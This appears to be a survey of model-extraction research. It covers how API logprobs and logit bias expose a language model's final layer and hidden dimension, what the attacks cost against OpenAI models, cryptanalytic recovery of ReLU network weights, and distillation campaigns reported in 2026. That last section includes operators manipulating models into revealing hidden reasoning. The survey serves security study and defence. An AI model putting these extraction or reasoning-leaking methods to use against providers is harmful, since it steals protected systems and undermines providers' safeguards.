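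Carlini and colleagues tested this on six open models with up to 65 billion weights. For five of them, the estimate was within 1 of the true hidden dimension. For GPT-2 Small, the estimate was 757 instead of 768, because the other 11 directions carried too little of the signal to register at the model's usual numerical precision.

The attack needs slightly more queries than the hidden dimension. It can work with logits for only part of the vocabulary, because any set with more tokens than the hidden dimension normally gives the same rank.

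### Why the layer is only partly determined

The same decomposition also gives the final layer W, but multiplied by an unknown square table G with as many rows and columns as the hidden dimension. In the five-token example, the first two columns of logits would already serve as W G.

No query can reveal G, because

(W G)(G⁻¹ h) = W h

Replacing the final layer W with W G and the hidden vector h with G⁻¹ h, where G is any invertible matrix, does not change the model's outputs. For example, every number in W could be doubled and every number in h halved. The outputs alone therefore cannot distinguish W from W G. In the small open model Pythia 70M, W has about 25.8 million numbers and G has 262,144, so this ambiguity is equivalent to about 1% of the layer.

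An attacker could in principle narrow down G. Most language models rescale the hidden vector to a standard length just before the final layer, so changes to the earlier layers can compensate for a rotation but not for every possible G. Using this constraint would remove about half of the unknown numbers, but Carlini and colleagues had no efficient way to do so. Providers also often store weights in 4 or 8 bits, and in principle just one choice of G would give values that fit this format. Finding that G is computationally hard in general.

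### What it cost to attack OpenAI's models

No commercial API returned all the logits. OpenAI's returned log probabilities for the five most likely tokens and let customers add a bias to chosen logits. The researchers took the most likely token as a reference, R, and added a large bias B to four others, which brought all five into the list. Softmax subtracts the same amount from every logit, so for each boosted token *i*

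zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − B

where y is the returned log probability. If B is 40 and the API returns −0.1 for the boosted token and −30.1 for the reference, the boosted token's original logit is 30 − 40 = −10 relative to the reference. Repeating this with four new tokens at a time gives the full list. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that takes about 25,000 queries per prompt.

The table gives the results, with costs in US dollars.

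| OpenAI model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding the dimension | Cost of recovering the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Found but not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Found but not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI had approved the tests, and it confirmed that all five dimensions were correct. The recovered layers of ada and babbage, two of its smaller, older models, matched the real weights to within 0.0007 once the researchers had corrected for G. Recovering both layers cost under $20. The researchers did not extract the GPT-3.5 layers because they wanted to protect the weights, and they withheld the GPT-3.5 dimensions at OpenAI's request. The paper's headline estimate of under $2,000 for GPT-3.5 Turbo's layer applies to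 the instruct version, and the other version would have cost about four times as much. Google's PaLM-2 was also vulnerable, but the researchers had permission to attack only the OpenAI models.

Finlayson and colleagues published an estimate of GPT-3.5 Turbo's embedding dimension. They collected nearly 6,000 outputs and found that the singular values dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true dimension was 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and faulty outputs can only raise the measured dimension. Models with that dimension typically have about 7 billion weights, although some designs have many more and use only some of them for each token.

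The measured range is better evidence than the guess. The confirmed dimension of babbage-002 is 1,536, which is not a power of two. A dimension of 4,608 (nine times 512) would also fit the measurements without assuming that any outputs were faulty.

### What the attack leaves hidden

The method recovers only the final layer. The researchers' blog post *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), which shares its title with their paper, explains that a single nonlinear step invalidates the argument, and such steps separate the final layer from earlier layers. In Llama 3 70B, the final layer has about 1.05 billion weights, or 1.5% of the total. Neither team recovered any training data. The rows of W correspond to vocabulary tokens, not documents.

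Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the layer by itself. The hidden dimension is more informative because wider models usually have more weights. The researchers also inferred from the outputs that ada and babbage use layer normalisation, one of two common ways to rescale the hidden vector. Layer normalisation first subtracts the average of the vector's numbers, which removes one dimension. The researchers detected the missing dimension after subtracting the average output from every output.

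The low rank also helps outsiders recover a prompt they can't see. *Language Model Inversion* (2023) showed that the probabilities for the next token contain a surprising amount of information about the text before it. In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) collected log probabilities for only about as many tokens as the model's hidden dimension, since the rest can be calculated from them. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, that means about 4,600 values per output instead of 100,277.

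The savings let them use the probabilities from many successive tokens of an answer. They trained a second model to reconstruct the prompt from these probabilities. On coding requests to Llama 2 Chat, it recovered 60% of the prompts exactly, compared with 17% for the best earlier method. On the newer Llama 3 Instruct, it recovered about 22% exactly.

### How providers closed the gap

The researchers notified the affected companies in December 2023. According to their blog post, Google changed its API after a standard 90-day wait and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. OpenAI's customers could still use a bias to influence which token the model chose, but the returned log probabilities no longer reflected the bias.

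This broke legitimate programs. In the OpenAI forum thread *Logit_bias does not work now*, a customer describes giving certain tokens a bias of 100 so that the returned list would cover only those tokens. The same method could have shown how a model divided its probability among the answers to a multiple-choice question. After the change, an unlikely answer might not appear in the list. Another change at about the same time partly helped users. The thread *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?* reports that the API began to return 20 log probabilities instead of 5.

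The change made the attack more expensive but still possible. An attacker can raise a token's bias until the model chooses that token, and the required bias shows how far its logit was below the highest one. In tests by Carlini and colleagues, the best method of this kind took 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 0.25 for the original attack. For a model like GPT-3.5 Turbo, Finlayson and colleagues estimated the cost at about $16,000 without log probabilities and $500 with them. In June 2025, Nazir and colleagues wrote that OpenAI's API still let customers work out any token's log probability by adjusting that token's bias.

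Two of OpenAI's latest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, don't support log probabilities, so OpenAI's guide *Using GPT-6.2* tells developers not to request them. The guide doesn't mention logit bias, but Microsoft lists both features as unsupported for OpenAI's reasoning models. None of these methods works when both are missing. Anthropic's models were never vulnerable to them, because its API did not offer logit bias.

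Some older models may still be exposed to the slower method. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a customer reports that gpt-5-chat-latest accepted a logit bias but refused requests for log probabilities. Nobody seems to have published the recovery of a layer from a closed commercial model since 2024, so it is unclear whether the attack still works on any of them. Gateways such as OpenRouter return log probabilities for some open models, but anyone can download those models' weights.

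### Output geometry as a signature

The property that reveals a model's final layer can also identify the model. In the five-token example, E's logit always equals B's logit plus twice A's. The logits 1, 2, 3, −1 and 5 can't have come from that model, because E's logit would have to be 4. Finlayson and colleagues showed in 2024 that a test of this kind could distinguish a saved version of Pythia 70M from the versions saved just before and after it during training.

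Customers could use the test to audit a provider. If a model's outputs change but still satisfy the old constraints, its final layer is probably the same, and the provider may have changed a hidden system prompt or only the earlier layers. If the constraints change, the provider has altered the final layer or replaced the model. But anyone who has collected enough outputs to learn the constraints can easily forge the signature by inventing probabilities that satisfy them.

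*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) describes a signature that is harder to copy. Rescaling the hidden vector to a standard length places it on the surface of a sphere, and the final layer stretches and turns that sphere into a many-dimensional ellipse. Every set of logits from the model lies on this ellipse. In a test with four open models, each model's outputs were several orders of magnitude closer to its own ellipse than the other models' outputs were. The test could also distinguish the final version of OLMo 2 from the version saved before it.

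With known methods, a forger would first have to work out the ellipse, which takes about d²/2 outputs for a model with hidden dimension d. Finding the linear constraints takes only about d. At OpenAI's prices in September 2025, the queries for the ellipse would have cost about $1,000 for babbage-002, $150,000 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and $16 million for a model with 70 billion weights at GPT-4 Turbo's prices. The computing time grows with the sixth power of d, and the researchers estimate that it would be thousands of years for the 70-billion-weight model. They extrapolated this from dimensions of 256 and below, and a faster method may exist.

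They suggest that a trusted third party could hold a provider's ellipse and use it to settle disputes. If a customer sued over a harmful answer and the provider denied producing it, the third party could check whether the answer's log probabilities lay on the ellipse. The customer would need log probabilities for thousands of tokens, which are no longer easy to get from commercial APIs. A dishonest customer could also assemble a false answer from genuine outputs to different prompts, so the third party would have to check that the outputs belonged together.

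*Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues, 2026) shows that a signature can work without probabilities, using only the order of the tokens from most to least likely. Five tokens have 120 possible orders, but a model with a hidden dimension of 2 can produce at most 20 of them. Large models can produce only a minuscule share of the possible orders. When the researchers trained Pythia 70M for one more step, which changed no weight by more than about 0.0001, the new version could not produce any of the 100 full rankings they had taken from the old one.

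Finding a final layer that matches a given set of rankings is provably NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case. But "unforgeable" is too strong a word in practice, because the proof covers the hardest cases, not typical ones, and it concerns forging a model's weights. Someone might be able to forge a single convincing ranking more easily.

Full rankings also leak the hidden dimension and an approximate copy of the final layer. The researchers replaced each logit with the token's position in the ranking and looked for the drop in singular values as before. The copy was much too rough to reproduce the signature, but it shows that hiding the probabilities does not fully protect the layer. For Pythia 70M, listing between 370 and 16,000 of the top tokens would reveal the signature without exposing a close copy of the layer. The researchers suggest limiting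 the number of listed tokens to the hidden dimension, which is 512 for this model.

Commercial APIs have typically returned 20 tokens, which is far too few for either purpose. But if a service lets customers ban tokens, they could still get a longer ranking by repeatedly banning the top token and asking for the next. This weakens one of the defences that Carlini and colleagues proposed in 2024, which was to replace logit bias with a list of forbidden tokens.

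## Recovering all the weights of a small network

To recover more than a network's final layer, an outsider has to work through the nonlinear steps between its layers. Cryptographers have found ways to do this for some networks, all far smaller than a language model.

### Solving equations

Logistic regression has no hidden layers, and each probability p that it returns gives one linear equation in its weights. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, therefore needed only d + 1 queries to recover a model with d inputs. With two inputs, the equation is

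log(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

The left side is called the log-odds. The outsider can compute it from the model's answer, so three queries are enough to find all three unknowns. Suppose the model returns 0.269 for the input (0, 0). The log-odds are −1, and both inputs are zero, so b is −1. For (1, 0) it returns 0.731, which has log-odds of 1, so w₁ is 2. For (0, 1) it returns 0.018, which has log-odds of −4, so w₂ is −3.

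Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average, and 113 at most, to copy a model trained on a public dataset. They also attacked models they had trained in their own accounts on the live services of Amazon and BigML. Copying a digit classifier on Amazon's service took 650 queries and 70 seconds.

Copying a model first can also reduce the number of queries needed to expose the people in its training data. Reconstructing the faces of all 40 people that one face-recognition model was trained on would have taken about 800,000 queries to the model itself. Researchers instead copied the model with 41,216 queries and reconstructed the faces from the copy, and the results looked the same as those from the original.

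A hidden layer makes the equations too complicated to solve directly. For a small network with 2,225 unknown numbers, the researchers adjusted a copy until its probabilities matched the target's on 11,125 queries. The copy then agreed with the target on more than 99.9% of test inputs. But this kind of search can produce weights that fit the answers without being equivalent to the original ones.

Finding weights that fit a fixed collection of answers is also hard in principle. Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues (2023), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, cite a 1993 proof by Blum and Rivest that deciding whether even a three-unit network can fit a given collection is NP-complete. Canales-Martínez and colleagues expect that an outsider who can choose the queries will avoid this difficulty by looking for inputs where the effect of a single unit stands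 out.

### Bends in a ReLU network

Most of this research concerns networks whose hidden units use ReLU, so a unit is off (outputs zero) whenever its weighted sum is negative. Such a network is piecewise linear, meaning that its output changes in a straight line until a unit switches on or off, at which point the line bends.

A minimal example has one input and one hidden unit:

f(x) = 3 · ReLU(2x − 4)

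When x is below 2, the sum 2x − 4 is negative and the output is 0. When x is above 2, the output is 6x − 12. The graph is flat up to x = 2 and then rises with a slope of 6.

An outsider can locate the bend by measuring the output and the slope at two points. At x = 0 both are 0, and at x = 5 the output is 18 and the slope is 6. The straight lines through these points with these slopes meet at x = 2, where the output should be 0, and a query confirms it. If the output at x = 2 had been different, there would be more than one bend between 0 and 5, and the outsider would search smaller intervals.

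The position of the bend and the change in slope don't reveal the weights 3 and 2 separately, because functions with different weights, such as 6 · ReLU(x − 2) and 1 · ReLU(6x − 12), can have the same graph. In general, multiplying a unit's incoming weights and constant by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number doesn't change the network's answers. This rescaling is a symmetry, like reordering the units within a layer, and queries can recover the weights only up to such symmetries.

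Multiplying by a negative number, however, switches the side on which the unit is on, so 3 · ReLU(4 − 2x) is positive below 2 instead of above it. Its slope still rises by 6 at x = 2, from −6 to 0. If the rest of the network added 6x − 12, the result would be the original f again. The bend alone therefore doesn't show on which side the unit is on. Determining this sign was the main obstacle to recovering larger networks.

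### Peeling off the layers

*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) extended the method to networks with several layers. It treated the problem as codebreaking because a cipher, like a neural network, alternates linear and nonlinear steps and depends on secret numbers.

1. The outsider searches along random lines through the space of possible inputs and collects bends.
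2. At each bend x, they measure the change in slope for each input separately, by computing [f(x + εe) + f(x − εe) − 2f(x)] / ε, where e is a step in one input and ε is a small number.
3. They sort out which bends belong to the first layer. Bends from the same first-layer unit give the same weights apart from scale, whereas a deeper unit gives different results in different places, because its input passes through whichever earlier units are on.
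4. They determine the sign of each unit.
5. They "peel off" the layer. Since they can now calculate its output for any input, they treat the second layer as the new first layer and start again.

Suppose a first-layer unit computes ReLU(2x₁ − 4x₂ + b) and its outgoing weight is 3. In step 2, the outsider measures a change of 6 for x₁ and 12 for x₂, so the second weight is twice as large as the first in magnitude. Increasing both inputs together gives a change of 6. If the weights had the same sign, the change would be 18, so their signs are opposite. The weighted sum, including b, is zero at the bend, so the outsider can solve for b.

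Deeper layers are harder to recover because the outsider can't set their inputs freely. About half of the units in the previous layer are off at any point, so one bend reveals only some of a unit's weights, and the outsider has to combine several bends. Errors also grow from layer to layer. An error of about 10⁻⁶ in the first layer became 10⁻⁴ in the second, which could make the third impossible to recover. The researchers solved this by using the rough copy to predict the positions of further bends, measuring the true positions with new queries, and recalculating the weights.

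The table shows some of their results. The error is the largest difference between the outputs of the copy and the original.

| Inputs, hidden units per layer, output | Weights | Queries | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784, 128, 1 | 100,480 | 3.0 million | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 10, 10, 10, 1 | 210 | 66,000 | 4 × 10⁻¹² |
| 40, 20, 10, 10, 1 | 1,110 | 228,000 | 9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 80, 40, 20, 1 | 4,020 | 371,000 | 7 × 10⁻¹³ |

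The largest of these networks, a digit classifier, took less than an hour to copy. An earlier method used fewer queries on a network of the same size, but its copy was off by as much as 34, whereas the copies by Carlini and colleagues are almost exact. However, the digit classifier has only one hidden layer, and the deeper networks are tiny.

### Finding the signs

If the layers narrow quickly enough, the outsider can find inputs that move a single unit up or down from its switching point, and see which movement changes the output. This method doesn't work on most useful networks, because they have a layer that is wider than its input. For those networks, Carlini and colleagues had to try every combination of signs in a layer. A layer of 20 units has about a million combinations, and a layer of 256 has about 10⁷⁷.

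Canales-Martínez and colleagues found a way to test each unit separately. The outsider starts at one of the unit's bends and changes the input slightly, in a direction that affects this unit much more than the others. The unit passes the change on to the output only when it is on, so the output tends to move more on that side of the bend. Other units sometimes hide the effect, so the researchers combined evidence from 200 points per unit. This method takes polynomial time, which grows like a fixed power of the number of units, while trying every combination takes exponential time, which doubles with each extra unit.

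They tested the method on an image classifier with eight hidden layers of 256 units and about 1.2 million weights. Finding all 2,048 signs took 32 minutes on a 256-core computer. They describe this as a sign-recovery attack, so it isn't evidence that anyone has extracted a whole network of that size. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) credits a paper at the cryptography conference Eurocrypt 2026 with showing that complete extraction from scores is feasible on trained networks.

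### Recovery from labels alone

A provider can make the attack harder by returning only labels. The outsider can no longer measure slopes, but can still find the decision boundary, the surface where the label changes, by taking two inputs with different labels and repeatedly halving the distance between them. In a ReLU network, this boundary is made of flat pieces, with a crease wherever it crosses a unit's switching point.

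*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) presents the first attack of this kind on ReLU networks. In experiments on networks with up to 100,000 weights, the attack took at most several hours on a single core. But Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, say that the method works only on a limited range of networks and takes exponential time.

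At Eurocrypt 2025, Nicholas Carlini and others presented a label-only attack that they said runs in polynomial time. The attacker finds a crease in the boundary, where a unit switches on or off, and measures the normal (the direction at right angles to the boundary) on each side. If the two normals had the right lengths, their difference would be a multiple of the unit's weights. The attacker can learn only the normals' directions from labels, so one crease shows only that the weights lie in the plane containing both normals. A second crease from the same unit generally gives a different plane, and the weights lie along the line where the two planes meet.

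Suppose a unit's weights are (1, 2, 0). At one crease, the outsider finds normals in the directions (0, 0, 1) and (1, 2, 1). In the plane containing them, the second coordinate is always twice the first. At another crease, the normals are in the directions (0, 1, 0) and (1, 3, 0), and in their plane the third coordinate is always zero. Only multiples of (1, 2, 0) lie in both planes.

To find the sign, the outsider moves along the decision boundary in opposite directions from a crease until a unit in a later layer switches. The switch tends to happen sooner on the side where the unit being tested is on, because the unit then affects the later layers. The method combines results from 100 to 1,000 creases per unit.

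In the 2025 experiments on trained networks, the researchers did not run the whole attack using only labels. According to Ito and colleagues, they tested the sign step with access to the networks' internals, which they used to calculate the normals and detect every switch without error. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, quote the researchers' statement that their timings leave out matching creases to units, which would have taken weeks. A later version of the 2025 paper adds a complete run using only labels, but on an artificial network whose weights did not come from training.

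### Units that hardly ever switch

The label-only attack needs creases from every unit that affects the output. Ito and colleagues (2025) found that some units in trained networks rarely switch, and that for certain units, the number of queries needed to observe a switch grows exponentially with the network's depth. For example, if the chance of finding a switch fell by a factor of ten with each layer, a unit ten layers deep would take about ten billion attempts.

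The attack can ignore a unit that is always off, because it contributes nothing to the output. But a unit that is always on adds its weighted sum to the next layer's input, so if the outsider leaves it out, the calculations for that layer are wrong and the attack can't continue. The attack therefore runs in polynomial time only if every unit that affects the output switches between on and off often enough.

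Earlier researchers knew about always-on units but didn't consider them a serious problem. Canales-Martínez and colleagues found them only in untrained networks, and the Eurocrypt 2025 paper calls them rare, which may be true of the networks tested. But one such unit can stop the label-only attack, so the polynomial claim holds only if the network has none.

Ito and colleagues also propose a remedy, which they call cross-layer extraction. It works because an always-on unit is a linear function. Suppose a unit computes ReLU(2x + 10), where x is always between 0 and 1. The unit would switch at x = −5, which never occurs, so its output h is always 2x + 10. If a unit in the next layer computes ReLU(3h − 33), this equals ReLU(6x − 3), which switches at x = 0.5. The outsider can find this switch and recover the combined formula without seeing the first unit switch.

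The resulting copy may have different weights from the original, but it gives the same answers as long as the always-on and always-off units stay that way. A unit that switches too rarely to be detected will affect few answers. The copy is therefore usable, but it isn't guaranteed to match the original on every possible input.

### New attacks in late 2026

Between August and October 2026, several teams made these attacks faster or extended them to harder targets. Chen and colleagues matched creases to units faster by calculating an approximate weight vector from each crease and grouping creases whose vectors were nearly parallel. Sorting 2,000 creases took about a minute, compared with about 847 hours for the Eurocrypt 2025 method. They also extended label-only recovery to convolutional networks with max pooling. Because a convolutional layer reuses its filters across the image, they could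 combine creases from different positions to recover its weights.

Ito and colleagues (2026) determine signs from the creases already collected. A unit's weights help shape the decision boundary on the side of a crease where the unit is on, so the angle between the boundary's normal and those weights varies more from crease to crease on that side. They combined this method with cross-layer extraction to run what they believe is the first complete label-only attack on trained deep networks.

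Other teams no longer assume that the outsider knows the network's design. The metamodels described earlier predict the design from patterns in the network's answers. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead shows how to deduce it while recovering the weights. The attacker guesses that a layer has one unit, then two, and so on, and tries the next step of the attack with each guess. If the guess is three units too high, for example, the weight vectors for the following layer end in exactly three zeros, which reveals the true width.

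*Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar clue in convolutional networks. Each unit takes input from only a small patch of the image, so its recovered weights are zero outside that patch. The size of the patch gives the size of the filter, and the distance between neighbouring patches shows how far the filter moves at each step.

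In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) studied Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative sums by a small number instead of replacing them with zero, as ordinary ReLU does. In the deepest hidden layer of their largest artificial network, they recovered the weight directions of 51 to 57 units with Leaky ReLU and none with ordinary ReLU. Leaky ReLU may have made recovery easier because it never blocks a signal completely, but the advantage did not appear in every layer and network.

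*Beyond Scalar Probes* (2026) uses all of a network's output scores together to recover its weights up to sign, so other methods are needed to find the signs.

The table separates what five of these teams did with queries alone from what they did with other help.

| Study | Answers used | Done with queries alone | Inside help, estimates and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Labels | Weights up to sign for two layers, and part of a third, in a network with four hidden layers of 64 units; both convolutional layers of LeNet-5, a small image classifier | Used internal gradients to find creases in a larger network; estimated the older method's time on it |
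| Ito and colleagues (2026) | Labels | Complete recovery of networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 units, except for units that are always or almost always off | Reported only sign recovery for a network with five layers of 128 units, where 506 of 510 signs were correct |
| Shen and colleagues | Scores | Complete recovery of fully connected networks with unknown depth and width | The outsider knows the number of inputs and outputs |
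| Liu and colleagues | Scores or labels | The exact design of every convolutional network tested, with complete recovery in some experiments | Relies on existing methods to recover the weights and the fully connected layers |
| Biswas and colleagues | Labels, plus inside information | No complete attack | Used gradients, values inside the network and some of the true weights |

Recovering all the weights from labels alone is an important advance, but the networks are very small. The copies gave the same label as the originals for over 98% of 100,000 random inputs, but testing on random inputs is not the same as testing on real images.

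A high rate of agreement doesn't prove that someone has recovered the weights. On their two smallest artificial networks, Biswas and colleagues reached 98.9% to 99.9% agreement. But when they stopped using the true weights to find signs, the signs became less accurate while agreement stayed high. On two networks that classify photographs, agreement was only 56.4% and 58.3%.

Label-only attacks also take a huge number of queries. Chen and colleagues used about 2.1 billion to recover LeNet-5's two convolutional layers, which contain roughly 2,600 weights. At $0.50 per 1,000 queries, Google's minimum price for its prediction service in 2016, those queries would have cost about $1 million.

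### Why language models are different

Scale is the most obvious difference. A language model with 8 billion weights has almost 7,000 times as many as the image classifier on which Canales-Martínez and colleagues recovered the signs. In the 2020 experiments, the 100,480-weight network took about 30 queries per weight, and the deeper networks in the table took about 90 to 310. Even at 30 per weight, that language model would take 240 billion queries, and each would have to return a precise score.

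A language model also isn't piecewise linear, and Carlini and colleagues say that piecewise linearity is the only assumption fundamental to their attack. In the step called attention, the model calculates from the text how much each token should draw on the others, then multiplies those amounts by values that also depend on the text. Multiplying these two changing quantities produces a curve, so the outsider has no straight pieces to measure. Many language models also replace ReLU with smooth functions, which have no bends.

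Smoothness doesn't make recovery impossible in principle. Canales-Martínez and colleagues cite a 1994 proof by Charles Fefferman that, for networks using the sigmoid, a smooth function, perfect knowledge of the outputs determines the network's design and weights, apart from trivial changes. The proof assumes perfect knowledge, which a finite set of rounded answers can't provide.

The attacks on small networks also depend on changing the input by tiny amounts. Someone who queries an image classifier may be able to brighten a pixel by a millionth, but a language model's input consists of whole tokens, which can't be changed by such small amounts.

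Numerical precision is a further problem. The 2020 attack assumes that the network calculates with 64-bit numbers, which hold about 16 significant digits. Language models commonly use 16-bit numbers, in which 1.0001 rounds to 1. In the 2020 experiments, an error of that size in the second layer was enough to prevent the attack from recovering the third. The noise in commercial log probabilities makes this worse.

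Without scores, an outsider would have to find a great many points where the model's preferred token changes. Near each point, the two leading tokens are almost equally likely, so random sampling gives different answers to the same query. Telling a probability of 50.1% from one of 50% takes about a million repetitions. Setting the temperature to zero, where a provider allows it, removes the sampling randomness, but small numerical variations can still change the answer when two tokens are nearly tied.

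## Training a copy on a model's answers

A rival can copy a language model's abilities without its exact weights by sending it many questions, collecting its answers, and training another model to respond in the same way. This is called distillation. The model that answers is the teacher, and the one that learns from it is the student. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller versions that are cheaper to run. In 2026 Google, Anthropic and OpenAI accused outsiders of distilling their models without permission.

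### Three standards for a copy

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes three goals in copying a classifier. A functionally equivalent copy gives the same output as the original for every possible input, which is the aim of attacks that recover weights. A high-fidelity copy gives the same answers as the original, including the wrong ones, on most inputs of some chosen kind, such as ordinary photographs. A high-accuracy copy is good at the task, whether or not it makes the same mistakes as the original.

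Suppose the original labels 90 out of 100 photographs correctly. A copy that matches the original's label on every photograph has 100% fidelity and 90% accuracy, while a copy that labels all 100 correctly has 100% accuracy but only 90% fidelity. Even the first copy may not be functionally equivalent to the original, because it could still disagree with it on images of random noise.

A thief who wants to use or sell the copy mainly needs accuracy. Fidelity matters more to someone preparing an attack on the original. Adversarial examples computed on a copy, for instance, are more likely to fool the original if the two models behave alike.

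To train a student, its builder collects inputs, gets the teacher's answer to each, and uses those answers where ordinary training would use the known ones. If the teacher returns probabilities, the loss for one input x is

loss = −Σₖ yₖ log f(x)ₖ

where yₖ is the teacher's probability for label *k* and f(x)ₖ is the student's. Suppose the teacher gives a blurred digit a probability of 0.90 of being a 7, 0.08 of being a 1 and 0.02 of being a 9. An ordinary label would say only "7", but these numbers also tell the student that the image looks a little like a 1. The builder can emphasise the less likely labels by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1. With T = 1.5, the value Jagielski and colleagues used in their main experiment, the three probabilities become 0.78, 0.16 and 0.06.

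The teacher was an image classifier trained on 1 billion Instagram photographs. The researchers queried it with public photographs from ImageNet and trained students on its answers. With about 130,000 photographs, the larger student had the right label among its top five guesses 84.8% of the time, compared with 83.5% for an identical network trained on ImageNet's own labels. With all 1.3 million photographs, the figures were 94.3% and 93.7%, and the teacher's was 97.2%. The gain over free public labels was small, but someone copying the model with unlabelled photographs would have needed the teacher to supply every label. Students that saw only the teacher's five highest probabilities did about as well, so withholding the rest gave little protection.

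A copier who has plenty of unlabelled data may need very few answers. On a collection of house-number photographs, 250 answers from the teacher were enough to train a student to 95.8% accuracy, close to the teacher's 97.4%. The student also learned from the rest of the 73,257 training images, without answers. A student trained on 4,000 answers without the unlabelled images reached 94.3%.

Fidelity is harder to achieve. Jagielski and colleagues trained students on small pictures of clothing, varying the random starting weights and the order of the data. These students agreed with the teacher on 93.4% of test images. Giving them the teacher's own starting weights and data order raised agreement only to 93.7%, because tiny numerical differences in the graphics hardware still changed the course of training. On random noise, agreement was 60% to 66%.

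*Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites 93.4% as the highest fidelity reached even with the teacher's training data and settings. That isn't a general ceiling, since students of the house-number classifier in the same 2019 study agreed with it on up to 97.6% of test images. The broader finding is that the teacher's answers don't determine how a student will respond to unusual inputs, so two students of the same teacher can disagree on them.

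### Learning from written reasoning

A student language model learns to predict the teacher's text one token at a time. Commercial services return at most a short list of token probabilities and often none, so the student's builder usually sees the token the teacher produced but not how likely the alternatives were. Longer answers partly make up for this, especially when they include the teacher's reasoning.

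*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) defines a trace as a sequence of intermediate steps followed by the final answer. Suppose a model is asked how many minutes pass between 9:40 and 14:15. A student model trained only on the answer, 275, has to find a method that produces it, and many wrong methods would fit. A trace might show that 9:40 to 13:40 is four hours, or 240 minutes, that 13:40 to 14:15 is another 35, and that the total is 275. Each step is easy to learn, and the student can write out similar steps for a new question.

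Developers have used this method for years. *TraceForge* (2026), a paper on generating such traces, mentions Orca, which learned from the explanations of larger models, and DeepSeek-R1, whose developers used reasoning data to pass its abilities to smaller models. A teacher can also grade the student's answers. The student writes several, the teacher picks the best, and reinforcement learning rewards the student for similar answers.

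The leading American companies now hide most of their models' reasoning and show customers a summary at most. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, describes an internal study of how much this withholds from a student model. The researchers trained two versions of the same student on a teacher model's programming and defensive cybersecurity work. One version received the teacher's exact reasoning, while the other received only the final answers, summaries and use of software tools that a customer would see.

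After the first round of training, the student with the exact reasoning usually did better on tests of cybersecurity skill. According to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), after additional training it stayed ahead only when it could use the largest amount of computation tested, and the other student did better with less computation. OpenAI takes the study as a sign that hiding the reasoning can limit the spread of hacking skills. The study only partly supports this, since a serious rival would probably do the additional training too.

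### The campaigns reported in 2026

Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against its Gemini model, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. OpenAI told the US Congress in February that the Chinese developer DeepSeek was using disguised methods to copy American models.

The most detailed accusation came on 23 February. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that three Chinese companies had over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. It says the companies got around this by using resellers, which spread requests over large networks of accounts and replaced any account Anthropic banned. One such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

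| Company | Exchanges | What the queries sought | Anthropic's stated grounds for naming the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and inoffensive versions of politically sensitive questions | Request data that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, computer vision, and the use of tools and computers | Request data that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
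| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and the use of tools | Request data, technical infrastructure, and timing that fitted its public product plans |

Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. Anthropic says that when it released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, dated 30 September, describes a campaign aimed specifically at hidden reasoning. It says the operators manipulated the models into reproducing the reasoning in readable form, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or entering a database. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*, the activity began on 1 July and peaked on 24 and 25 July, when OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious requests from more than 4,000 users. OpenAI traced related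 activity to over 15,000 users and says it had stopped the campaign by 28 July. It attributes a "core cluster" to people associated with Moonshot AI, but doesn't know whether everyone involved was working together.

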